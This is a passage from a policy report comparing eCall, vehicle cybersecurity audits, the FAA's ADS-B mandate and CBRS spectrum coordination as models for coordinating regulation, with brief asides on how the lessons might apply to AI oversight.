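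Mobile operators would have to pay to keep the old networks open, and type approval gives governments no power over them. The EU required carmakers to install the devices and member states to equip the call centres, but it didn't require operators to run those networks for as long as the cars lasted. LS Telcom therefore considered changes to operators' spectrum licences, network sharing and financial incentives. EENA's *112 Day 2026* (2026) called for operators to delay the closures until emergency calls over 4G and 5G work reliably for everyone.

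The closures will probably cause few additional deaths. In a worst case for Sweden, Andersson estimated that losing eCall in about 800,000 vehicles would cause one to four additional deaths over five years. This estimate is low partly because eCall was expected to save few lives there. 5GAA (2024), an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, used the high rate of false alarms to question whether the old devices were worth preserving. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they might have to pay to upgrade the devices.

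The 2015 regulation required only a connection over a public mobile network, but the detailed standards used to test the devices locked carmakers into 2G and 3G. The regulation gave the Commission the power to update those standards, but an update does not change the devices in cars already sold.

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024), authorities have had to refuse approval to new vehicle types without eCall for 4G and 5G since 1 January 2026. From 1 January 2027, they must also treat the certificates of conformity of new cars with the old devices as invalid, even if the design was approved years ago. This time the EU has given existing designs one extra year instead of an open-ended exemption. ADSLZone's *Si vas a estrenar coche en 2027* (2026) confirmed on 3 December that the registration deadline still stood.

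A later amendment, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.7.2025* (2025), made the change cheaper by allowing testers to accept an approved device without another full-scale crash test if the manufacturer replaces only its communication part. It also requires new types approved from 2028 to support eCall checks at periodic vehicle inspections, so that inspectors can find out whether a device still works years after approval.

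The European Commission gave existing call centres until 1 January 2026 to prepare for calls over 4G and 5G. They must also keep accepting the older kind of call as long as any network that can carry it remains open in their country.

Many cars registered in Britain since September 2025 have the new eCall device, but the telephone system is not yet ready for it. In *Next Generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* (2026), the British government warned drivers not to rely on the device in an emergency before 31 March 2027, when it expects to finish upgrading the system. Until then, eCall may protect the owner of a new car less than the owner of an older one, because older devices use Britain's 2G networks, which will not close until 2029 and 2030.

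De Winkel projects that about 72 per cent of Dutch cars and vans will have the 4G and 5G version of eCall in 2040, and 90 per cent in 2050. Andersson notes that a generation of mobile networks lasts around ten years, and warns that eCall rules tied to particular technologies may never achieve their goal. The new devices could well become obsolete before most of the fleet has them. A licence condition for AI would also need to allow for upgrades.

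### Auditing the carmaker

UN Regulation 155 differs from eCall in requiring a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cyber security management system before it can get approval for a car. This system is the set of procedures and responsibilities the company uses to deal with the risk of hacking. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that the agency, Britain's approval authority, reviews these procedures and interviews the people involved. A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, applies the same method to software updates.

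The auditors examine how the manufacturer identifies risks, tests its cars, and detects and responds to attacks. The procedures must cover the whole life of a model, including the years after production ends, and must deal with weaknesses that suppliers introduce. The authority assesses the particular car only after this audit. It checks that the manufacturer has assessed the car against a list of known threats, such as stolen encryption keys and fake messages, and tests samples to see whether the promised protections exist.

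The certificate lasts for at most three years, which makes this form of type approval much more like a licence. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report on new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. If its reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and may then withdraw approval from the vehicle types that depended on it.

| Rule | What the authority assesses | Date for new types | Date for existing designs |
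|---|---|---|---|
| Original eCall | A device | March 2018 | None in the eCall regulation |
| eCall for 4G and 5G | A device | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 155 | A company's procedures and each vehicle type | July 2022 | July 2024 |

The second deadline for Regulation 155, which came two years later for small-series cars, forced manufacturers to decide whether older models were worth updating. Porsche stopped selling the petrol-engined Macan in the EU because converting its platform would have cost too much (CarSifu, *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules*, 2023). Porsche also withdrew the Boxster and Cayman, and Volkswagen dropped the Up and the Transporter T6.1 van (Kaufmann, *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, 2024). Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, said the company would otherwise have had to fit a completely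 new electronic architecture.

Carmakers may have exaggerated the effect of the regulation, since it gave them a convenient explanation for ending models that were already near retirement. Volkswagen admitted that the T6.1 had little time left and that its successors were already on sale. S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, checked nine models that the press had listed as victims of the rule and could confirm only five, three Porsches and two Audis. It thought upgrading an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, which is a small sum for a popular car but harder to justify for one that sells slowly or has a year left. Mercedes-Benz told Kaufmann that the rules had not affected its range. Hogg (2024) suggested that Chinese manufacturers might benefit from the gaps that European models left.

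Regulation 155 gives carmakers a common standard but doesn't connect them to a common system. Each company can design its own defences if it can persuade auditors that they are adequate. A Renault's defences protect it whether or not Volkswagen has passed an audit, and the two companies' cars don't need to communicate with each other. This gives manufacturers more freedom than eCall does and makes it less likely that one outdated technology will disable millions of devices at once.

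The yearly reports come closest to a shared system, because an attack that works against one manufacturer's cars may work against another's. But each manufacturer sends its reports to its approval authority or technical service, and the regulation doesn't require either to warn other carmakers.

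## How did aviation regulators get aircraft to broadcast their positions?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the busiest US airspace to aircraft that do not broadcast their positions. Owners had almost ten years to install the equipment, and those who stay out of busy airspace still do not need it. The rule brought the airlines and much of the private fleet onto one system. But it did not require aircraft to receive each other's broadcasts, and some military aircraft could fly without transmitting. Both gaps were present when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

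### Transmitting and receiving

Controllers traditionally follow aircraft by radar. Primary radar bounces a signal off an aircraft, while secondary radar sends a query that the aircraft's transponder answers. Under Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its own position, usually from satellite signals, and transmits it without waiting for a query. The transmitting equipment, ADS-B Out, sends the aircraft's identity, position, altitude and velocity. The receiving equipment, ADS-B In, picks up broadcasts from other aircraft and information from ground stations, and can show nearby traffic on a cockpit display.

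ADS-B Out, the transmitter, mostly helps people other than the pilot who installs it. Controllers can locate the aircraft more precisely, and nearby pilots with receivers can see it. Installing a transmitter is therefore close to the public-good game, in which each firm prefers to let its rivals pay. The receiver, ADS-B In, benefits the pilot directly and becomes more valuable as more aircraft transmit. A regulator could reasonably require the transmitter and let pilots decide whether to buy a receiver. But a receiver that prevents a collision also saves the people in the other aircraft, so pilots may buy too few.

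In *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010), the FAA explained that controllers could not use the broadcasts for surveillance unless all the aircraft in an area had suitable equipment. It also thought that funding two main surveillance systems indefinitely was not feasible.

### Ten years' notice

The FAA proposed the rule in October 2007 and received about 190 comments. It had already set up a committee from the aviation community to advise on the mandate, and it asked the committee to respond to the objections. The committee reported in September 2008, and the FAA invited comments on its recommendations. The FAA published the final rule on 28 May 2010, with a compliance date of 1 January 2020.

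The committee supported that date but persuaded the FAA to loosen the technical requirements. The proposal would have required every aircraft to report its position to within 30 metres and to carry two antennas. The final rule required accuracy only to within 0.05 nautical miles (about 93 metres) and a single antenna, because controllers needed no more than that.

Some commenters wanted an earlier deadline and others a later one. The FAA reasoned that most airlines could install the equipment during scheduled maintenance if they had until 2020. It also planned to finish its network of ground stations by 2013, so that pilots and controllers would have about seven years to gain experience with the system. Europe's call centres had much less lead time before eCall became compulsory.

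Aircraft owners who had installed equipment early did badly. About 7,500 aircraft in the United States were already transmitting some data under an older standard, but only about 1,500 of them sent enough to be useful to controllers. The FAA considered using their broadcasts before 2020 and estimated that the resulting improvements to controllers' planning software could produce $72 million in benefits for $31 million in costs. It decided against this, partly because many owners would have had to pay an estimated $15,000 per aircraft for an interim upgrade and then pay again to meet the final rule.

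Other owners had good reason to wait, since the FAA expected growing demand to lower some prices. It forecast that an average of only 577 aircraft a year would install the equipment in the first three years, compared with a total of 247,317 by 2035. This slow start is consistent with Farrell and Saloner's excess inertia, which a distant deadline does little to overcome until the last few years.

### Closing the airspace

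The rule covers all airspace from 18,000 feet up, where airliners cruise, and the controlled airspace around busy airports. It also applies within 30 nautical miles of certain major airports, in most airspace above 10,000 feet, and over part of the Gulf of Mexico. A small plane that stays low and far from large airports usually doesn't have to comply. Balloons, gliders and other aircraft built without an electrical system are partially exempt.

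Unlike type approval for cars, this approach largely avoids grandfathering. A 1965 aircraft needs the equipment to enter the airspace, just as a new one does. Owners can also decide whether access is worth the price of the equipment, which makes the rule easier to defend than a requirement for every aircraft in the country.

A pilot without working equipment can ask air traffic control for a deviation. If the equipment breaks, the pilot may ask at any time, for example to fly to a repair shop. If the aircraft never had it, the pilot must ask at least an hour before the flight. Controllers can attach conditions or refuse because of their workload, the weather or the amount of traffic. These deviations let the FAA accommodate unusual flights without exempting a whole class of aircraft.

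Checking compliance is unusually easy because the ground system can monitor the quality of the broadcasts. The FAA relied on this monitoring instead of adding an inspection requirement. Radar also shows controllers any aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The regulator of a shared AI system might find compliance harder to check, since an unreported incident looks the same as no incident.

The FAA called the rule performance-based, and owners could use any position source that was accurate and reliable enough, but the broadcasts had to follow one of two standards. Airliners use the international link at 1090 megahertz. Below 18,000 feet, pilots may instead use a link at 978 megahertz, which has room for free weather information. An aircraft that receives on only one link cannot directly pick up broadcasts on the other, so ground stations retransmit each link's messages on the other.

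Many commenters wanted a single link but disagreed about which one. Boeing and several airline groups worried that translation would add delay and create a point of failure. An association of private pilots pointed out that aircraft on different links would be invisible to each other outside ground-station coverage. The FAA replied that the delay was too small to affect the first uses of the system, but conceded it might limit later ones. It kept both links because some owners had already bought equipment for one and some for the other, and because a single link would have made one group pay to meet another group's needs. A translator can therefore bring reluctant users into a shared system, but someone has to maintain it, and it may restrict what the system can do later.

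### Who paid and who gained

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost between $3.3 billion and $7.0 billion in total from 2009 to 2035, and bring benefits of between $6.8 billion and $8.5 billion. Discounting, which gives less weight to money further in the future, makes the comparison much less favourable because owners had to pay for equipment before 2020 and most of the benefits came later.

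| Discount rate | Costs ($ billion) | Benefits ($ billion) | Best case ($ billion) | Worst case ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 to 7.0 | 6.8 to 8.5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 per cent | 2.74 to 5.47 | 3.98 to 5.03 | 2.29 | −1.49 |
| 7 per cent | 2.15 to 4.11 | 2.09 to 2.74 | 0.59 | −2.02 |

At the higher discount rate, the rule's benefits exceed its costs only if costs are near the bottom of the range and benefits near the top. The summary counted savings in fuel and time, lower carbon dioxide emissions, and the value of extra flights as benefits, but it did not put a figure on lives saved. An association of regional airlines objected that nobody had validated the efficiency claims, and the FAA agreed that they were partly "conceptual". The estimates were also forecasts, so they cannot show whether the rule's actual benefits exceeded its costs.

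Much of the cost fell on general aviation, which includes most flying outside the airlines and the military, such as recreational and corporate flights. In its proposal, the FAA estimated that equipping these aircraft would cost between $1.2 billion and $4.5 billion. It later estimated the benefits to general aviation at up to $200 million, at most a sixth of the lowest cost estimate. Pilots' groups argued that small aircraft contributed little to the congestion the rule was supposed to relieve, and that the equipment could cost more than some old aircraft were worth.

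The FAA admitted that general aviation would face significant costs, but argued that the whole system would benefit. To improve the deal for general aviation, it dropped the requirement for a second antenna, which made the equipment cheaper, and promised to explore extra services, such as surveillance at lower altitudes and better information for search and rescue. It also considered limiting the rule to the highest airspace and the busiest airports, but refused because it would have lost some of the savings from closing radars.

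It also refused to exempt small piston-engined aircraft, about 150,000 of which would need the equipment. Fewer than 5 per cent of these aircraft used the 35 largest airports, but many flew within 30 nautical miles of them. An exemption for small airlines would have forced controllers to keep two main surveillance systems. Exemptions caused much the same problem in the coordination game.

Small companies had more trouble bearing the cost. In the FAA's sample of 34 small operators, the equipment would cost more than 2 per cent of annual revenue for about 35 per cent of them, and more than 5 per cent for seven of them. Large airlines could negotiate discounts, and the agency concluded that the rule would make it harder for small operators to compete, but it went ahead anyway. The FAA didn't expect to save money itself, because the new ground stations would cost more than it would save by closing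 radars.

### Did the deadline work?

The FAA kept its January 2020 deadline. In 2016 it began offering a $500 rebate to the first 20,000 eligible owners of single-engine piston aircraft, though a typical installation cost several thousand dollars. Roughly 100,000 of the slightly more than 200,000 active US aircraft had the equipment by the deadline. Many owners did not need it because they never fly where the rule applies. The FAA also gave airlines until the end of 2024 to replace some older satellite receivers that could not always meet the accuracy requirement.

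Europe set a narrower rule and took longer to enforce it. Its 2011 regulation covered aircraft that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or cruise faster than 250 knots, which left out most light aircraft. Airlines had until December 2017 to equip existing aircraft. The European Commission postponed the deadline to June 2020, then to December 2020 during the pandemic, and gave operators with an approved plan until June 2023. The European rule spared private pilots most of the cost that American pilots complained about, but it left pilots and controllers with less complete information about light aircraft traffic.

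There is better evidence that the rule put transmitters in aircraft than that it prevented accidents. Daniel Howell and Jennifer King, analysts at a company working for the FAA, found in 2019 that light aircraft and air taxis with ADS-B In receivers were about half as likely to have an accident as those without. But the rule did not require receivers, and owners who chose to buy them may also fly newer aircraft or take more care. The FAA said that an earlier trial in Alaska had a noticeable effect on safety. Critics replied that the trial also gave pilots terrain warnings and took place in unusual flying conditions. The FAA accepted that the results did not carry over to the rest of the country and left them out of its estimate of benefits.

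### Why the FAA did not require receivers

Many commenters on the 2007 proposal thought the FAA had chosen the less valuable half of the system. Airlines, manufacturers and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, argued that most of the benefits would come from ADS-B In. Private pilots' representatives wanted it to stay voluntary because most of their members could not afford it.

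In 2010, the FAA called it "premature" to require ADS-B In receivers, because the standards for aircraft-to-aircraft uses were at an early stage and nobody had shown the benefits of equipping every aircraft. Waiting was sensible, since locking thousands of aircraft into an immature standard is expensive. The agency planned to work out a strategy with industry by 2012, but it set no deadline for a decision, and no mandate followed. The NTSB had recommended making ADS-B In compulsory since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

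Relaxing the accuracy requirement made the first mandate affordable, but it may also have made the next one less useful. The FAA warned that transmitters meeting the new minimum would not support every use of ADS-B In, including some that alert pilots to traffic on runways. Owners could voluntarily buy better equipment, but a pilot's runway display would still depend on what other owners had bought.

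On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines flight from Wichita was approaching Reagan National Airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing everyone on both aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the helicopter was flying without ADS-B Out because of security concerns, although it was only on a training flight. The airline pilots did not have the receiving equipment that the NTSB had recommended (Salina Post, 2026).

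The NTSB concluded that ADS-B technology could have prevented the crash (Daleo, 2026, *Cruz Says Congress ‘Very Close’ to Finalizing ADS-B In Mandate*). A receiver in the helicopter could have picked up the airliner's broadcast, but a receiver in the airliner would have had to rely on the FAA's ground stations, which can relay the radar position of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The FAA had once planned to shut down this relay when every aircraft had a transmitter. The Department of Defense and others doubted that every aircraft ever would, and in 2010 the FAA agreed to consider keeping the relay as a backup.

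Equipment was only part of the problem. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for running a helicopter route close to an airport's approach path and relying too heavily on pilots to keep clear of each other by sight. An Army investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" (Roll Call, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*, 2026). The NTSB issued 50 recommendations, and 47 were still open in November 2026 (Daleo, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*, 2026).

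### The dispute over military aircraft

The 2010 rule gave the military no general exemption. The FAA said military aircraft had to meet the same performance requirements as civilian ones, but promised to negotiate agreements with the Department of Defense to accommodate national defence missions. In 2019 it amended the rule so that aircraft on sensitive government missions could get permission to stop transmitting. It makes sense to hide an aircraft's position during a secret operation, but the military also trains in airspace crowded with passenger aircraft, and an exemption written for sensitive missions can spread to routine flights.

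Congress has been trying to close both gaps. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, but the House failed to advance it. In April 2026 the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. The NTSB urged the two chambers to settle their differences that summer (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

On 17 November, the leaders of the transport committees in both chambers announced an agreement in principle that any civilian aircraft required to carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The airline pilots' union welcomed the deal but wanted receivers built into the cockpit with visual and audible alerts, not portable devices. Built-in receivers would probably give airline crews better warnings, but they would also cost more.

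The agreement did not cover the military, and the two armed services committees joined the remaining negotiations. Senator Maria Cantwell wants military aircraft to meet the same standards as other aircraft in shared airspace. The pilots' union wants them to transmit and receive under rules that the FAA sets and oversees. Military commanders have reason to keep some flights hidden, since anyone with a cheap receiver can follow a broadcast. An exemption limited to particular missions would let them do so with less risk to airline passengers than one covering every military flight. Someone outside the military would also need to check how often commanders used it.

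Congress had not passed a law as of 20 November 2026. Senator Ted Cruz expected one before the end of the year, but Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate's aviation subcommittee, told an industry meeting he would not be surprised if none passed by then, Daleo reported.

### Landing fees and jet trackers

Before 2010, pilots warned that a system designed for safety would be used for other purposes. They feared that officials would watch every flight, punish minor breaches or charge new fees. The FAA replied that pilots had no right to privacy in the national airspace and that the rule itself created no fee. This reply covered only the FAA's own intentions, but anyone with a receiver can collect the broadcasts because they aren't encrypted. The FAA thought encryption would limit their use internationally.

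Enthusiasts now run networks of receivers and publish flight data online. In 2020 Jack Sweeney, a student, started an account that posted the movements of Elon Musk's private jet. Journalists and campaigners use the same data to study the travel and emissions of wealthy people. Owners complain that the tracking endangers them. The 2010 rule allowed some pilots on the 978-megahertz link to transmit a temporary random code, but they could not receive air traffic control services while using it. The 1090-megahertz standard had no such feature. The FAA later began giving some owners alternative codes that public registers do not link to them.

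Airports also use the data to collect landing fees, since a broadcast that identifies the aircraft makes it easy to send a bill. Section 105 of the ALERT Act would stop public bodies and private companies from using ADS-B data to raise revenue from aircraft owners without their consent. Airports could still charge landing fees if they identified the aircraft in some other way. The Senate's bill has no such limit.

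Todd Hauptli, who heads an association of airport executives, told senators that airports needed the data to collect existing fees, which help pay for safety projects (Ryan, 2026, *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill*). Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a campaign group, called the section a tax break for private jet users and said it could make state and local taxes harder to collect. The Congressional Budget Office expected the lost revenue to be small (Ryan, 2026, *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act*).

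The campaign group also commissioned a poll of 1,000 likely voters. At first, 36 per cent supported the limit, 25 per cent opposed it and 39 per cent weren't sure. After they heard arguments on both sides, 28 per cent supported it and 49 per cent opposed it. Most of the voters had probably never thought about the question before.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, sides with the private pilots. He told senators in May 2026 that ADS-B was meant for safety and that his agency had discouraged airports from using it to collect revenue. Montana, Florida and Louisiana have already restricted such billing for at least some private aircraft. Section 105 would go further than these billing limits by generally preventing officials from opening a civil investigation on the basis of ADS-B data alone. Pilots might find the system easier to accept, but regulators could lose a useful way of spotting dangerous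 flying. (Aviation's voluntary incident-reporting scheme makes a similar trade by offering pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties.)

Hauptli acknowledged that some pilots had threatened to switch off their transmitters to avoid fees. Doing so would break the 2010 rule, which requires any aircraft with ADS-B Out to transmit at all times, even outside the airspace where the equipment is compulsory. An owner who flies only outside that airspace can legally avoid the fees by never installing a transmitter. Billing may therefore discourage voluntary adoption more than it leads pilots to switch off equipment they already have.

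## How do spectrum rules make radios obey a shared coordinator?

An aircraft owner who has installed a transmitter can still switch it off, and the FAA can respond only afterwards. By contrast, in the band of American spectrum that the FCC calls the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), a radio must get permission from a coordinating database before it transmits, and must keep renewing that permission while it is on the air. Hundreds of thousands of radios belonging to rival companies now work this way. The arrangement seems to have protected the Navy's radars, but it does much less to protect the companies from each other.

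### Approval before sale

A receiver picks up every signal that reaches it on its frequency, so a strong unwanted signal can drown out a weak wanted one, which is called interference. A company that turns up its transmission power serves its own customers better but interferes with its neighbours' signals, so every company has a reason to turn up its power whatever the others do. A quiet band is therefore a public good, as in the five-firm example.

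Regulators' basic remedy is equipment authorisation, the radio version of type approval. A laboratory tests a sample of the design for its power and any stray signals outside its intended frequencies. An approved design gets an identifier, the FCC ID. The US rules for this band, *Part 96—Citizens Broadband Radio Service* in the government's online eCFR, allow manufacturers to market only certified types of transmitter.

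But a test before sale cannot account for where the buyer will put the radio. A model that would be harmless in Kansas might disrupt a warship's radar from a rooftop in Virginia. Regulators have traditionally dealt with this by keeping other users out of whole areas or bands. In 2010, NTIA, the agency that manages the federal government's use of spectrum, concluded that protecting military radar in the 3.5 GHz band would require large exclusion zones. The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission's Rules with Regard to Commercial Operations* (2015) records that NTIA later found a way to shrink the zones by about 77 per cent and suggested that sensors could make even the remaining areas usable when no radar was operating.

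### How a radio gets and loses permission

Suppose an internet provider near the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, wants to put a high-power base station on a mast. A professional installer registers it with a company that the FCC has approved to run a coordinating database, called a Spectrum Access System. The registration includes the station's serial number, FCC ID and position (to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically), the height and direction of its antenna, and a contact for the owner.

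The coordinator checks the FCC ID against the regulator's list of authorised equipment and must refuse service to an uncertified device. It then works out which channels are free at the device's location and grants one, setting a maximum power. A high-power station may radiate up to about 50 watts per 10 megahertz, and a low-power one up to 1 watt.

The coordinator has to consider neighbouring radios because interference adds up. The limit that protects a satellite ground station, for example, covers the combined signal from all CBRS radios on the same channel within 150 kilometres. If equally strong signals from ten radios together just reach the limit, the coordinator can admit an eleventh radio only by moving it to another channel or reducing a radio's power.

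Phones and home receivers that connect to the station may transmit only if they can decode its authorisation signal, so the condition also applies to equipment that never contacts the database.

Industrial Networking's *What is CBRS?* explains that the station must also send the coordinator a regular message, called a heartbeat, to keep its grant active. If the heartbeats stop, permission lapses within minutes, so a station that loses its connection stops transmitting instead of continuing unsupervised.

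If a warship off Norfolk switches on its radar, sensors near the coast detect the signal and alert the coordinator. According to the eCFR, the coordinator then has 300 seconds to suspend the affected stations or move them to a free channel. A station must follow the coordinator's instructions within 60 seconds, and the devices connected to it must follow the station's instructions within 10 seconds. The FCC can also order coordinators to shut down stations that break its rules.

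All this depends on the radio following the coordinator's instructions, so equipment authorisation still matters. To get a certificate, the manufacturer has to describe how the device resists software tampering, and the device may take its operating limits only from approved coordinators. Someone with an illegal transmitter can choose not to register it, and the FCC then has to track it down as it would in any other band.

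### Protecting the Navy without tracking its ships

Some companies suggested keeping information about military use of the band in a government-run database. The FCC thought this information was too sensitive to keep and instead required private operators to run the sensors. Neither the sensors nor the coordinators may connect to military databases or store data on the movements of military systems. The Navy can therefore benefit from the shared system without joining it or announcing where its ships are. Aviation regulators, by contrast, had to choose between hiding a military aircraft and letting nearby pilots see it.

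However, the sensors reduce the band's capacity, because commercial radios near them have to transmit weakly enough for the sensors to detect distant radar. WinnForum, the industry forum that writes the technical standards for CBRS, calls the areas around sensors "whisper zones" and considers sensing very wasteful of spectrum. The sensors also detect only radar, so Rysavy Research (2022) doubted that the same method would work in bands with other military systems.

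The alternative is for the military to book frequencies in advance. In 2023 the FCC ordered coordinators to use a military scheduling portal to protect certain defence sites, according to Communications Daily (2024). Scheduling needs no whisper zones, but CSMAC (2023), a committee that advises NTIA on spectrum, warned that the military might reserve more time than it needs. The committee also reported that federal events had occupied excessive amounts of spectrum for longer than expected.

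### Three tiers of users

The coordinators enforce an order of priority among users.

| Tier | Who uses it | How they get access | Protection from interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Military radar and satellite ground stations | Existing rights | From both lower tiers |
| Priority access | Holders of a ten-year licence for a 10-megahertz channel in one county | Auction | From general users and other priority licensees |
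| General access | Almost anyone with a certified radio | Registration with a coordinator | None from other general users |

The FCC issues no more than seven priority licences per county, and one company may hold up to four. General users can operate anywhere in the band, including on a priority channel in places where the licensee isn't using it, so a company cannot keep others off a channel by buying a licence and leaving it idle.

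Internet providers and utilities already used the top third of the band. A utilities' association asked the FCC to grandfather their systems permanently, but the FCC protected them only for a limited period. After that, the operators could bid for priority licences in the lower part of the band or become general users.

### Competing coordinators

AT&T wanted the FCC to commission and control the coordinating software, arguing that this would keep users' information safer. The FCC replied that competing developers would produce better systems, and that owning the software could tie the agency to an expensive support contract. It chose to certify several private companies as operators.

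An applicant to run a coordinator must first show how it would meet the FCC's rules. If the FCC conditionally approves it, the agency's staff test the system and then open it to public testing, with advice from NTIA and the Department of Defense. Approval lasts five years and is renewable. The rules specify what a coordinator must achieve but leave most of the protocols to industry. WinnForum maintains the standards and the digital certificate system that coordinators, radios and installers use to prove their identity.

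Competing coordinators have to cooperate closely for this to be safe, because each station registers with only one of them. If two coordinators each counted only their own customers and let them reach the full interference limit, the combined signal would be twice the limit. The rules therefore require coordinators to share the data needed to prevent this, and Industrial Networking describes a nightly exchange among all of them. They must also calculate the protected areas around priority users in the same way. Otherwise a coordinator could attract customers by making more generous assumptions about interference. The companies can compete on price and service but have little room to compete by relaxing protection. This arrangement would be a useful model for certified operators of AI monitoring.

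The FCC still worried that one coordinator might gain enough power to control who could use the band, which it called a "back-door 'license'". Microsoft wanted to bar coordinators from holding priority licences, because they would then be assigning channels to their own rivals. Google, which later became a coordinator, argued that a ban would discourage companies from investing in the system. The FCC let coordinators hold licences but required them to assign frequencies without discrimination. It relied on automation and customers' ability to switch coordinators to prevent abuse.

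The FCC also relies mainly on competition to control fees. Coordinators may charge any user a reasonable fee, and the FCC can order changes if someone complains and it finds the fee unreasonable. T-Mobile objected that priority licensees would pay twice, once at auction and again to a coordinator. The FCC considered this an ordinary cost of doing business, but said it might step in if a competitive market failed to develop.

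Outages are harder for competition to solve. Customers can eventually leave an unreliable coordinator, but their stations lose permission within minutes when its system fails. The eCFR requires coordinators to cooperate to ensure continuity of service, but it does not guarantee customers a minimum uptime or specify who takes over in an emergency.

A coordinator that leaves at the end of its five-year term must give another approved company its data, including the list of registered stations and the internet addresses those stations use to reach the coordinator. It may charge a reasonable price for the transfer. The transfer rule does not mention a coordinator that collapses partway through its term, when its engineers may already have gone.

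### Did the system work?

NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024) counted 400,403 active CBRS base stations and similar fixed devices on 1 July 2024, 270,621 more than in April 2021. About two-thirds were in rural areas, and 82.7 per cent of US counties used at least one channel. Growth has since slowed sharply. A letter by Senators Lujan and Fischer (2026) put the number of active radios at over 422,000 in March 2026, and supporters cited by Telecompetitor counted more than 442,000 deployed. Even by the higher count, the band had added fewer devices since July 2024 than the 78,058 it added in 2023.

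The benefit of live permission is clearest near the coast. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *New First-of-Its-Kind Report Provides Analysis of Early CBRS Deployment Data* (2023) found 128,351 active devices in January 2023 in counties affected by radar protection, where 232 million people live. It concluded that fixed exclusion zones would have barred all these devices. That number may be somewhat too high, since a zone need not cover a whole county, but even half of it would have been more than a fifth of all the devices in the country at the time.

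The evidence on interference with the Navy is encouraging but thin. At a panel summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026*, Mary Claire York of the cable industry's association said that users had shared the band with the Navy with "no interference instances", but cable companies use CBRS and want to keep the present rules. An absence of reported incidents could also mean that the Navy does not disclose them, or that the coordinators are more cautious than necessary. The federal measurement agency NIST (2024) has presented a draft plan for independently testing how well the system protects radar.

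General users have more reason to complain. *Saving Private Cellular* points out that a coordinator must approve a general user's request as long as it doesn't threaten the higher tiers, even if the new station will interfere with a neighbour's. The paper says this leaves coexistence "largely to chance". This affects most radios in the band, since 96.3 per cent used the general tier in July 2026, according to Neenan (2026), in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*.

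Confidentiality makes the problem worse. In 2015 the FCC told coordinators to publish registration data with the owners' identities hidden, but the current rules forbid coordinators to disclose details of individual stations to the public without the owner's consent. The Open Technology Institute (2024) asked the FCC to let users see the locations and authorized frequencies of nearby stations. It also wanted stations to report the channels they actually use, because a grant shows only what a station is allowed to do.

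By September 2023, CSMAC had interviewed 26 organisations. It found broad support for the system but complained that there was no defined process for improving it. The designers had deliberately started with cautious assumptions, which took years to correct. That December, the committee unanimously approved a report endorsing the framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Advisory Committee Endorses Improvements to Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2023).

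### The dispute over power

Large mobile carriers think the FCC gave up too much to make sharing possible. CBRS has lower power limits than neighbouring bands, and Urgent Communications' *Will the FCC raise CBRS power levels?* reports that Verizon and Dish wanted higher ones. A stronger signal covers more ground, so a carrier needs fewer towers. Tom Power of BigStar told the Technology Policy Institute's panel that the current limits make rural coverage particularly expensive. He also said most CBRS networks provide ordinary wireless services that could run in other bands.

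CTIA, the mobile industry's association, argues that federal device counts overstate coverage. A base station in a county doesn't mean most residents can use it. The number of devices can even be a misleading measure of success, because low power forces operators to install more of them.

The 2020 auction of priority licences raised $4.6 billion, or 22 cents per megahertz per person covered. Licences in the nearby 3.45 GHz band sold for 73 to 74 cents. Paroma Sanyal, an economist at the Brattle Group, attributed the gap more to bidders' uncertainty about how priority and general users would affect each other than to sharing itself. She added that auction prices leave out some of the value of smaller networks, such as those run by factories and schools. Priority licensees have until 2030 to meet their service requirements, so it is too early to judge their investment.

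Part of the carriers' gain from higher power would be a loss to users who built their networks around the present limits. The Washington Examiner's *Don't let big carriers wreck America's most innovative spectrum band* (2026) calculates that higher power could cut data speeds at some factories a thousandfold and reduce a major airport's network capacity by nearly a third. The forecasts come from an opponent of the change, but they fit the way interference accumulates.

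In 2024 the FCC opened a review of the rules, asking whether to allow higher power, change how sensors are approved, allow CBRS offshore and extend the military scheduling portal. The review was still pending in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power*. An FCC official had told the Technology Policy Institute's panel that the agency had more immediate goals. CBRS users also fear an auction, because a 2025 law ordered the sale of 800 megahertz of spectrum and did not exempt their band.

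### Why other coordinated bands fared differently

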